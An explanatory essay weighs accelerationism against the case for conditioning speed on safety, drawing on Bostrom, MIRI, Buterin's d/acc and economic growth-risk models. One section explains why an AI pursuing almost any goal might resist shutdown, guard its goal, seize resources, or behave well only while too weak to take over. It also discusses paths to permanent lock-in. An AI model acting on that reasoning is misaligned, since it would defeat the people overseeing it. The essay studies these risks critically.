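| Andreessen's techno-optimism | People, through cheaper goods and new cures | Yes | Planners cannot, but builders can push it | Poverty, stagnation or a shrinking population |
| The welfare case | People alive now and their descendants | Yes | Yes, at least partly | More death and misery than slower progress would bring |
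| Succession | The machines, and people for a time | Not in the long run | Partly, by shaping the heirs | Heirs with nothing about them worth valuing |

Suppose that over the next ten years faster AI makes most people richer, but also helps terrorists start epidemics that cut average life expectancy by five years. Someone who wanted speed for the sake of human welfare would have to admit it was a mistake, unless slower progress would have been even worse. The outcome would also count against Andreessen, who has made checkable promises of longer lives and a growing population, though he might blame regulation. Verdon could ask whether civilisation was still growing overall. Land would have no reason to be surprised, since he wrote in the second paragraph of *Meltdown* that the "body count climbs".

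The u/acc writers make a forecast, and they also refuse to make acceleration conditional on human welfare. Evidence can count against the forecast, for example if governments steer a major technology successfully for several generations. But no number of deaths could refute the second position, because the writers never offered human welfare as a reason for acceleration. The philosopher Reza Negarestani made a similar complaint about Land in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), attacking a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

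That criticism is a little unfair if it means only that no experiment could settle the matter, since no experiment could settle whether torture is wrong either. But a person who condemns torture can give a reason that most people will recognise. Someone who thinks no outcome is better than another has no comparable reason to prefer a fast process to a slow one. If a programmer asked why she should work faster, Andreessen could cite vaccines and cheap energy, while Garton could only tell her to do as she liked.

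## The charge that it ignores catastrophic risk

A programmer who takes Garton's advice and works on whatever she likes may still hurt other people. If her accounting software has a bug, customers complain and she fixes it. If she helps to build something that kills everyone, nobody will be left to complain. Critics of accelerationism think this possibility rules out any unconditional case for speed. Their argument comes in many versions, but the main steps are these:

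1. Some technologies that people may develop could kill everyone or fix a bad order in place for good.
2. Either outcome would be a terrible loss.
3. Nobody would get a second attempt.
4. The faster people develop such technologies, the less time they have for safeguards, meaning tests, limits, delays and protective technologies that reduce the chance of catastrophe.
5. Most of the people in danger never agreed to it.
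6. People can slow or redirect development enough to reduce the danger.
7. So they should make speed conditional on safety.

Critics rarely say that extinction would be a loss, or that people can do something about it, because both seem obvious. Land rejects the first claim and Berger rejects the second.

For the argument to hold, catastrophe must be a real danger, but it needn't be likely. People fit smoke alarms even though most houses never burn down. Much of the dispute is about whether the danger is real.

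### An invention nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one more through luck than care.

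He takes his example from nuclear physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban the research, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and the police could not confiscate all the glass.

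Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths today, well short of extinction. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology posed an existential risk, and Bostrom defines a stricter version for existential risks.

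He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- It could let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as in the story of the glass and the battery.
- It could give powerful states a reason to attack, for example by letting whoever strikes first destroy all the other side's missiles.
- It could tempt millions of people into small harms that add up to a disaster. Bostrom imagines a planet where greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three.
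- It could have a hidden flaw, so that people who mean well and cooperate fully still destroy themselves by accident.

Scientists have already made mistakes of the last kind on a smaller scale. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they made their mistake in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

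The case of easy destruction bears most directly on u/acc, because Berger expected small firms and individuals to gain the room to act that large organisations lose. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

Winning over half of the willing attackers would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, and the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. With 8,000 willing attackers, the chance that there are enough is log₁₀(8,000)/5, or about 78 per cent. With 4,000, it is about 72 per cent. Halving the number of attackers therefore cuts the risk by about a thirteenth, or 8 per cent, in line with Bostrom's rough estimate of 5 to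 10 per cent.

None of this shows that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom calls that an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. History is little help, because if anyone had drawn a fatal ball, no one would be around to study it. Survivors couldn't tell whether they had been lucky or the urn had no black balls.

### Why an AI with almost any goal might seek control

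Many critics think advanced AI is the most likely black ball. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, made this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes a shorter version of the argument.

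Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if they hated no one. AI researchers now call this instrumental convergence. Suppose a shipping company gives a very capable AI system the goal of moving as much freight as possible over the next fifty years. It will move no freight if someone switches it off, and less than it could have if engineers give it a different goal. With more money, computers and ports, it could move more. A system that planned well would therefore tend to resist shutdown, protect its goal and acquire resources, although nobody asked it to. Much the same would be true if its goal were to prove theorems or cure malaria.

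Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI does not want to kill anyone because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. But a machine can pursue a goal without being alive. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces and changes its plans when something blocks them, though it presumably has no feelings about doing either.

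A toy model shows how a system may avoid shutdown, almost regardless of its goal, simply because staying on leaves it more outcomes to choose from. The system must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, a single outcome, and the other leads to *n* different possible outcomes. If the system's goal ranks all the outcomes at random, the best one lies behind the second door with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 75 per cent when *n* is 3 and 99 per cent when *n* is 99. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a more general result of this kind.

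Real systems differ from the model because developers do not choose goals at random and can try to train a system to accept shutdown. They can also give it smaller tasks. A system that has to move freight until Friday has much less reason to seize a port than one that has to move it for fifty years. Turner himself has cautioned against treating his theorem as a forecast about trained systems.

MIRI replies that training shapes a system's behavior but does not guarantee its goals. A tiger can learn not to eat its trainer without caring whether she lives. MIRI also argues that the decisive test can happen only once. A system too weak to take over might behave well because it expects to be stopped otherwise, so its developers would find out whether they had succeeded only after it had a real chance of taking over.

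Much of the case depends on this last argument, which is hard to test. If good behaviour from weak systems is poor evidence of safety, it is hard to say what evidence could reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer, but the complaint in their title is fair. The danger can still be real, and people can reason sensibly about an event that can happen only once, as Teller's colleagues did. But those physicists could calculate with well-tested theories, and nobody has anything comparable for the goals of AI systems.

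A review in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, whether a system with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system appears. People may learn a good deal about control if they spend ten years with systems that are dangerous but beatable, but they will learn very little if the change to superhuman systems takes a month.

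MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in soon, far higher than most AI researchers estimate in surveys. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, that they did not mean the book's title to express complete certainty. The case against unconditional speed does not depend on a figure anywhere near 90 per cent, because a chance of one in twenty would be reason enough to take precautions.

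### How acceleration could end in permanent rule

People could also lose control permanently without dying out. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* describes a slow route in which AI systems gradually gain power and resources because they are better than people at acquiring them. This would not require any system to rebel. A bank might let software approve its loans and later set its strategy, and competitors would have to follow or lose business. After a few decades, people might have no practical way to take the decisions back.

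A small group could reach a similar position by keeping control of the machines. Rulers have always needed other people to collect taxes, staff prisons and fire guns, and those people can refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler whose soldiers were obedient machines would not face such refusals.

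Surveillance has also needed a lot of labour. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and also used many informers. Bostrom imagines a system in which everybody wears a camera and microphone around the neck and software monitors the recordings. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, governments could watch everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of world output.

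This is a serious problem for Berger, who thinks society is becoming too complex for any controller to follow. His forecast depends on complexity growing faster than the controller's ability to deal with it, and advanced AI could reverse that. He also expected a politics built on encryption. But Bostrom points out that a state with cameras everywhere would not have to break codes, because it could watch people type. Berger could reply that the people under surveillance would have AI too, but this would help them only if they could get it without the state's permission.

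Many tyrannies have ended because the tyrant died and his successors wanted something else. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. Software could store a ruler's wishes exactly, correct errors by comparing copies, and keep enforcing those wishes for as long as machines kept replacing the hardware. Their argument is about what is technically possible and leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

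For people who want acceleration because they hope it will end power, permanent rule is a worse prospect than extinction. People under domination have sometimes escaped, gone on strike, rebelled or outlived their rulers. Permanent rule by one system or group would prevent all of these. Acceleration would then have produced the most complete domination in history, and anyone who had supported it unconditionally would have had no grounds for stopping it earlier.

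This objection applies less to Garton, who never promised that acceleration would end power. But he hoped that the state as a form would decay, so a process that ended in an indestructible state would disappoint him too.

Many effective accelerationists think competition will prevent such an outcome. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, they argue that the best protection against one dangerous AI is a thousand good ones. The article compares this to the American gun lobby's claim that only good citizens with guns can stop armed criminals.

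The argument has some merit against the risk of monopoly, because a system with strong rivals would find it harder to take over. But having many systems does not help much when attack is easier than defence. If one system designs a virus that spreads around the world in a month, and the other thousand need a year to produce and distribute a vaccine, most of the harm will happen before the vaccine arrives. The thousand might also share a flaw, especially if a few companies had trained them all in similar ways.

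### The people who never agreed

The makers of a dangerous technology usually bear only a small part of the risk. Bostrom calls the part that falls on others a risk externality. He imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would end all life on Earth, and that they needed ten more years of study to be sure. Waiting would have been far better for humanity, but they might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would not wait. A farmer in Bolivia would have faced the same risk as the scientists without knowing there was a decision to make.

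A defender of speed can answer that people impose risks on each other all the time, as drivers do when they slightly endanger pedestrians without asking them first. But pedestrians can vote for lower speed limits, and they benefit from ambulances and deliveries. If a driver kills a pedestrian, the family can sue, whereas extinction would leave no one to pay damages or receive them.

A better answer is that slow progress also harms people without their consent. A woman with a disease that faster research would have cured did not agree to wait. No policy will have everyone's agreement, so consent alone cannot determine how fast technology should develop. But consent does give people a reason to prefer choices they can reverse. A government that delays a technology for too long can end the delay. That comes too late for anyone who has died in the meantime, but nobody can recover from extinction.

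The charge is especially hard to answer for accelerationists who object to power, because a company that exposes the whole world to a danger nobody else can refuse or escape has a very one-sided relation with everyone else. Company directors approve specific projects, though a u/acc writer might say that no company really decides anything because nobody controls the process. If competition forces directors to go ahead, they can ask for rules that bind their competitors as well.

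### What "ignores" can mean

Garton and Land do not ignore catastrophic risk. Garton raised Yudkowsky's concerns to reject them, and Land himself uses the idea of instrumental convergence. The charge of ignoring it fits Berger better, because his argument against collective steering would be the same whether the process led to prosperity or extinction.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, whose author Land once called a "monkey socialist" for wanting the economy to serve human purposes, divides accelerationists by how they respond to the risk of extinction. Some are optimists who believe that technology has always been good. Others openly accept extinction. Still others work at AI laboratories and think their work will probably kill everyone, but cannot think of anything better to do. The charge that they all ignore the risk obscures these differences.

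The optimists think catastrophe is very unlikely. Truthdig quotes Verdon as saying that an existential catastrophe from AI has a "zero or near zero probability". He also says that e/acc aims to reduce existential risk to life as a whole, and that stagnation is far more dangerous than growth. He therefore rejects the claim that AI could kill everyone, but he is not indifferent to whether it does.

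Verdon's confidence is hard to justify. To know that the risk is close to zero, he would have to answer the three questions in the Lawfare review, which nobody can yet do. The good record of past technology is not enough to answer them. Some of the people described in Palladium say that humans benefited from technology because nothing else was as intelligent as they were, and that advanced AI would change that.

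Other accelerationists think that if catastrophe is coming, nobody can prevent it. Berger's forecast suggests the same, because a collective that cannot steer the process cannot steer it away from catastrophe. On this view, critics are wrong to think that people can slow or redirect development. The Palladium essay objects that talk of inevitability serves mainly to demoralise opponents.

Bostrom's answer is more useful because he agrees that stopping technology altogether is hopeless, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But even if people are bound to develop everything they can, they may still be able to affect the order. The United States had nuclear weapons for about 17 years before it began fitting them with coded locks against unauthorised use. If the locks had come first, the world would not have had to rely on the good sense of individual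 officers in those years. Changing the order of two inventions takes far less control than directing history, so Berger's argument from complexity does not rule it out.

Some people do not count human extinction as a loss, or at least not as one that should stop anything. Land is the clearest case among accelerationists, but some leading figures in AI have said similar things. Yudkowsky and Soares quote several of them in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another online supplement to their book. Richard Sutton imagines that AI systems have killed everybody and wonders whether it would be so bad. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

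*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people find the risks of AI painful to think about, so they are drawn to ideas that make humanity's replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may help explain why such views spread, but it does not show that they are false. Belief in doom can be attractive too, for instance to people who like to feel they have seen what others missed.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the view itself. They care about minds of every kind, not only human ones, and think humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they expect that a machine built in haste might feel nothing, might value nothing that anyone else would find worthwhile, and might prevent other civilizations from arising anywhere it could reach. Anyone who hopes for a universe full of strange and varied minds therefore has a reason not to hand the universe to the first mind able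 to dominate it. Yudkowsky and Soares give little evidence that most artificial minds would be like this, and systems trained on human writing may turn out less alien than they fear.

*The standard case for delaying AI* argues that if AI systems killed everybody, they might go on to build a civilization of their own, so the loss would not have to include all the value of the future. This is a fair correction to people who want to delay AI for the sake of trillions of descendants, but it does not make the deaths of the 8 billion people alive now any less serious.

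The value of a successor to humanity would depend on what it was like. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* considers whether it would be conscious and whether it would consist of distinct individuals. How the change happens also matters. A commenter on *Unpicking extinction* sees nothing especially bad in humanity gradually turning into something else, but finds it hard to regard a murderer as a worthy successor. So even someone who rejects human survival as the measure of value has reasons to find out what is being built while it can still be changed.

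### Would safeguards concentrate power?

Someone who distrusts power may accept that the danger is real and still fear that the safeguards against it could lead to permanent rule. MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with other advanced AI work confined to a few monitored places. Bostrom thinks that full protection against black balls would require close surveillance of everyone and a global authority able to compel states. He admits that such surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and he warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never allow an experiment that could show people a better way to live.

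This is the best reply accelerationists have, but it applies to some safeguards much more than to others.

| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Who gains power over others |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and germ-killing lamps in public buildings | Epidemics, whether natural or deliberate | Hardly anyone |
| Synthetic DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers only | Home-made pathogens | The suppliers and their inspectors |
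| Outside inspection of AI companies | Unsafe systems, and secret control over them | The inspectors, at the companies' expense |
| A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Loss of control to an AI system | The governments that enforce it |
| Constant surveillance of everyone | Any easy means of mass destruction | Whoever runs the system |

Bostrom suggests the DNA rule as a partial measure that would avoid most of the dangers of general surveillance. The rule would annoy amateur biologists and give a few suppliers a valuable privilege, but it would not give anyone the power to rule the world.

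Developing AI at unrestricted speed can also concentrate power. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI systems, and if one of them got far enough ahead, it could gain power that nobody voted to give it. An accelerationist who rejects every safeguard because it strengthens somebody has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to unrestricted speed.

### Speed with conditions

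Bostrom proposes "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or as soon as possible afterwards. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bombs easier to build and would do little to lower the price of nuclear energy. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. A scientist or a charity can act on this advice without waiting for a world government.

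Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a rival to e/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called it d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good, but he thinks advanced AI carries unusual risks. He wants people to accelerate whatever makes defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, clean air, secure software, and tools that help readers check claims without a central censor. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves.

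He also takes the fear of concentrated power seriously. In nine polls, he asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group, such as a company, a government or an international body. A majority chose delay every time. His followers don't represent the general public, but they did not put speed first even though many of them like technology and distrust authority.

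The main difficulty with d/acc is telling defence from attack. A program that finds weaknesses in software can help an owner repair them or a thief exploit them. Some dangers may also have no adequate defence. Bostrom warns that attack could keep its advantage even after technology is fully developed, in which case better timing would only postpone the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that secure software is unlikely to hold off an opponent much cleverer than the people who wrote it.

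In January 2025 Buterin considered what to do if superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready. He preferred to start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that was not enough, he suggested giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies. Because this is much more central control than d/acc normally allows, he proposed that each signature cover all the chips or none, so that no one could shut down a rival's computers while keeping their own running.

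## What models of growth and extinction risk show

Buterin's emergency brake would delay progress in AI by a year or two. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a year of progress is worth and how much safer waiting would make people. Economists and philosophers have worked on this problem since 2003. Their models are far too simple to predict a catastrophe, but they help show which facts the case for speed depends on.

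### What a year is worth

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with a reason to settle space quickly. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, it would mean about 10²⁹ fewer.

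Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or delay technology by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

The trade-off is easier to follow with smaller numbers. Suppose history lasts 1,000 years and improves steadily, so that life at year *t* is worth *t*. Its total value is the area under a straight line, 1,000²/2. Now suppose a burst of invention puts everybody one year ahead on that line.

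| Case | Calculation | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1,000²/2 | 500,000 |
| One year ahead, and history still lasts 1,000 years | (1,001² − 1²)/2 | 501,000 |
| One year ahead, but the end also comes a year sooner | (1,000² − 1²)/2 | 499,999.5 |
| One year ahead with the full 1,000 years, but a 1% chance of immediate extinction | 0.99 × 501,000 | 495,990 |

The head start adds 1,000 to expected value, and a 1% chance of extinction reduces expected value by about 5,000. The speed-up stops being worthwhile when the extinction risk reaches 1,000/501,000, or about 0.2%.

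The break-even risk is lower when the future is longer. If history lasts *T* years, a one-year head start adds *T* to a total of *T*²/2, so the break-even risk is about 2/*T*, or two in a million for a history of a million years. A bigger head start justifies more risk. Getting 100 years ahead in the original example would be worth a risk of up to 17%, so someone who expects AI to deliver a century of progress at once can reasonably accept more danger than someone who expects a year of progress.

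### Does the end move too?

The third row of the table illustrates a problem that the philosopher Toby Ord raised in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). History will end at some point, and much of the value of moving progress forward by a year depends on what ends it. Advocates of progress often imagine an endless future instead, in which the advance simply gives people better years. The sun will burn out on the same date however advanced people are by then, so if they get a year ahead, they skip a year at today's standard of living and gain one at the final standard. But a war fought with some future weapon may come a year sooner if people invent the weapon a year sooner. In that case, they skip a year at today's standard without gaining one at the end.

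The missing year subtracts only half a point in the table because life at the start of the example has almost no value. If the value of life instead starts at 100 and climbs to 1,100, an earlier end subtracts 100.5, while the head start still adds 1,000 if the end is fixed. Speeding up then does more good than harm on average if there is more than a 9% chance that the end is fixed. Ord makes much the same calculation in a footnote, where final years are ten times as good as present ones and the threshold is 10%. He thinks this may be a promising way to defend the case for progress.

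Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. He points out that natural dangers are small, since humans have survived for some 2,000 centuries and the fossil record suggests a natural extinction risk below one in 1,000 per century. Human-made dangers look larger, and those are the ones that progress could bring forward. Ord would accept a case for advancing particular kinds of progress, but he notes that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some of it is good, then advancing the rest must be even worse than advancing everything.

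### How much danger is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered a society whose AI makes it richer but might kill everyone in any given year. A planner has to choose how long to keep using it. In the simplest version, consumption starts at *c*₀ and grows at rate *g* while the AI runs, the annual risk of extinction is *δ*, and the planner picks the number of years *T* that maximises

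e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Expected welfare depends on the chance that everyone is still alive and on how good life is at the level of consumption they have reached. One more year of AI raises consumption by *g* but kills everyone with probability *δ*. The planner should therefore stop when *g* = *δv*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

Suppose that *g* is 10%, *δ* is 1%, and a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer, which economists measure with *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income does a person as much good as the last, and when *γ* is 2, each doubling does half as much good as the one before.

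| *γ* | Years of AI before stopping | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

The technology and its danger are the same in every row. Economists usually estimate *γ* at between 1 and 2, a range too wide to determine whether the planner should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or a much smaller one.

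Jones also considered AI that helps people live longer, and found that people should accept much more risk in that case. This makes sense because even the rich would gain a lot from ten more healthy years, whereas a tenth television adds little to anyone's life.

The planner's decision can also depend on whether a pause makes AI safer. In 2024, Houlden extended Jones's model to allow a pause during which safety improves. According to a correction from August 2025, a programming error had kept the original code from finding the best policy in some cases, and with the new code the best policy in those cases is to pause. In work of this kind, even the basic advice on whether to pause can be fragile.

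Society can also spend money to reduce the danger from AI. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, refers to his later work on how much it should spend. A rough calculation suggests that the sum could be very large. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth over $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per head.

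### When speed is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) contains the best formal argument for speed. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has a stake in the subject because he runs an investment fund that bets on AI. They distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from staying at a stage of development, as when two countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch and might fire them by mistake in any year. Transition risk comes from moving to a new stage, as when physicists worried that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

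Moving faster reduces state risk because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. If *δ*(*A*) is the annual danger at technology level *A*, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances, the total danger over all of history is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*

and the chance of survival is e^(−*X*). A hundred years at an annual risk of 0.1% gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Crossing the same stage in fifty years gives 4.9%.

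By this reasoning, stopping at a dangerous stage is worse than passing through it. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening within about 700 years and eventually becomes practically certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. People might be safer for a while, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

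Speed helps only if something safer lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think growing wealth may provide it. In their model, technology would allow people to consume *A*, but they can keep only a share *x* of this and give up the rest for safety. The annual danger is

*δ* = *δ̄A*^*α* *x*^*β*

so it rises with technology and falls as people make sacrifices. Poor people need what they have and accept dangerous technologies that make them richer. Rich people lose less by giving something up and have better lives to protect. If *γ* is above 1, and sacrifices are effective enough (*β* greater than *α*), a sensible planner first lets the danger rise and later pushes it down fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting. If *γ* is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually. The authors call the rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have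 used for pollution.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) presents the case for speed, which is that faster growth can leave fewer dangerous years to get through, even if it makes each year more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own example suggests that acceleration has a modest benefit. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the annual risk is about 0.1% today and peaks around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so the jump would be a mistake if it carried a risk of catastrophe above 1.1%. The figures are illustrative, but people who hope to escape danger by moving faster need a safe way to do it.

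In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Above it, they have to choose between wealth and safety, so even this result does not support unlimited acceleration.

### When speed makes things worse

Advancing faster may not reduce transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the annual risk depend on *Ȧ*^*ζ*, where *ζ* measures how strongly that risk rises with the speed of technological advance. Doubling the speed halves the time a transition takes but multiplies the annual risk by 2^*ζ*, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(*ζ*−1). The total halves if *ζ* is 0, stays the same if it is 1, and doubles if it is 2. Jones's model corresponds to a value of 1, because each step carries the same risk no matter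 when people take it.

A value above 1 is quite possible if people need time to learn from one step before taking the next. For example, if a company needs six months to find the flaws in an AI system but builds a more powerful one every three months, it will have built two more by the time it understands the first.

In the model, careful policy can make fast transitions safer, because one safety measure may protect against several dangers. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses works no matter how many laboratories might release one. But the paper acknowledges that many precautions must be repeated for each source of danger. If ten laboratories open instead of one, each needs its own protective equipment.

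Faster progress can also make catastrophe more likely when safety improves at its own pace. In one of the paper's examples, danger grows with technology as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time, while protection reduces it by a factor of (1 + *t*)² however fast technology advances. If *k* is 0.5, the danger added up over all time is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for good. If faster progress raises *k* to 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Some of what makes AI safe may work this way. For example, a faster computer does not help a parliament pass a law sooner, which was Land's point about the shrinking time to decide.

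A further problem with the argument from wealth is that somebody must spend the wealth on safety. An objection quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, is that countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they are. The United States was the world's richest country in the 1960s, when its number of nuclear warheads peaked. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, raise a similar doubt about AI, since countries may fail to coordinate, or the values of AI systems may become fixed before people are rich enough to insist on safety.

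Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent of its output. They think this greatly understates what people give up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation, among other things. But the planner in their simulation makes no sacrifices for safety until the danger peaks around 2049, which would be too late if the decisive years for AI came before then. In another copy of the forum discussion, a reader wondered why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people who discuss AI risk mostly talk about the next 20 to 100.

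In his 2020 version, Aschenbrenner had already written that if larger economies are much more dangerous and safety research yields less and less, people may be unable to prevent an eventual catastrophe, even with continued growth.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the subject but counted only people who are alive now. He compares them to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching with a risk *x* of killing everybody increases life expectancy when

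(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below 97%. The 2003 and 2026 papers seem to contradict each other, but Bostrom changed who counts, and in 2003 he had already warned that people who care only about existing lives would put more weight on speed.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that people would live for 1,400 years with superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The figure also depends on valuing one person who lives for 1,400 years the same as 35 people who live for 40. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the threshold would be 83%. If value stayed proportional to length but future years were discounted by 3% annually, the threshold would be 44%.

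Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom accepts more risk than most people would, but his case depends on AI benefiting humans. For many settings, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

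The best length of a pause depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best pause on Bostrom's figures is about seven years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. Another year would lower it by roughly two percentage points, but slightly more than 2% of existing people would die during that year. The best pause would be less than two years if research removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, and no pause would be worthwhile if it removed only 1%.

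Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by assuming a constant death rate. Under that assumption, an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With the real rate, the seven-year wait becomes eleven or twelve years.

The best wait is longer still for someone who cares about humanity's survival and not only about people alive today. Ordinary deaths do not end the species, so the relevant risk of waiting is that some other existential catastrophe happens in the meantime. Under a rule that Bostrom credits to a 2021 model by Binder, people should wait until the annual improvement in safety is no greater than this background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait in the same example is about 21 years.

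*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity. The post warns that selfish people who want to prolong their own lives would rationally accept even more risk. If such people decide when to launch AGI, better safety methods could encourage them to launch sooner without making anyone safer.

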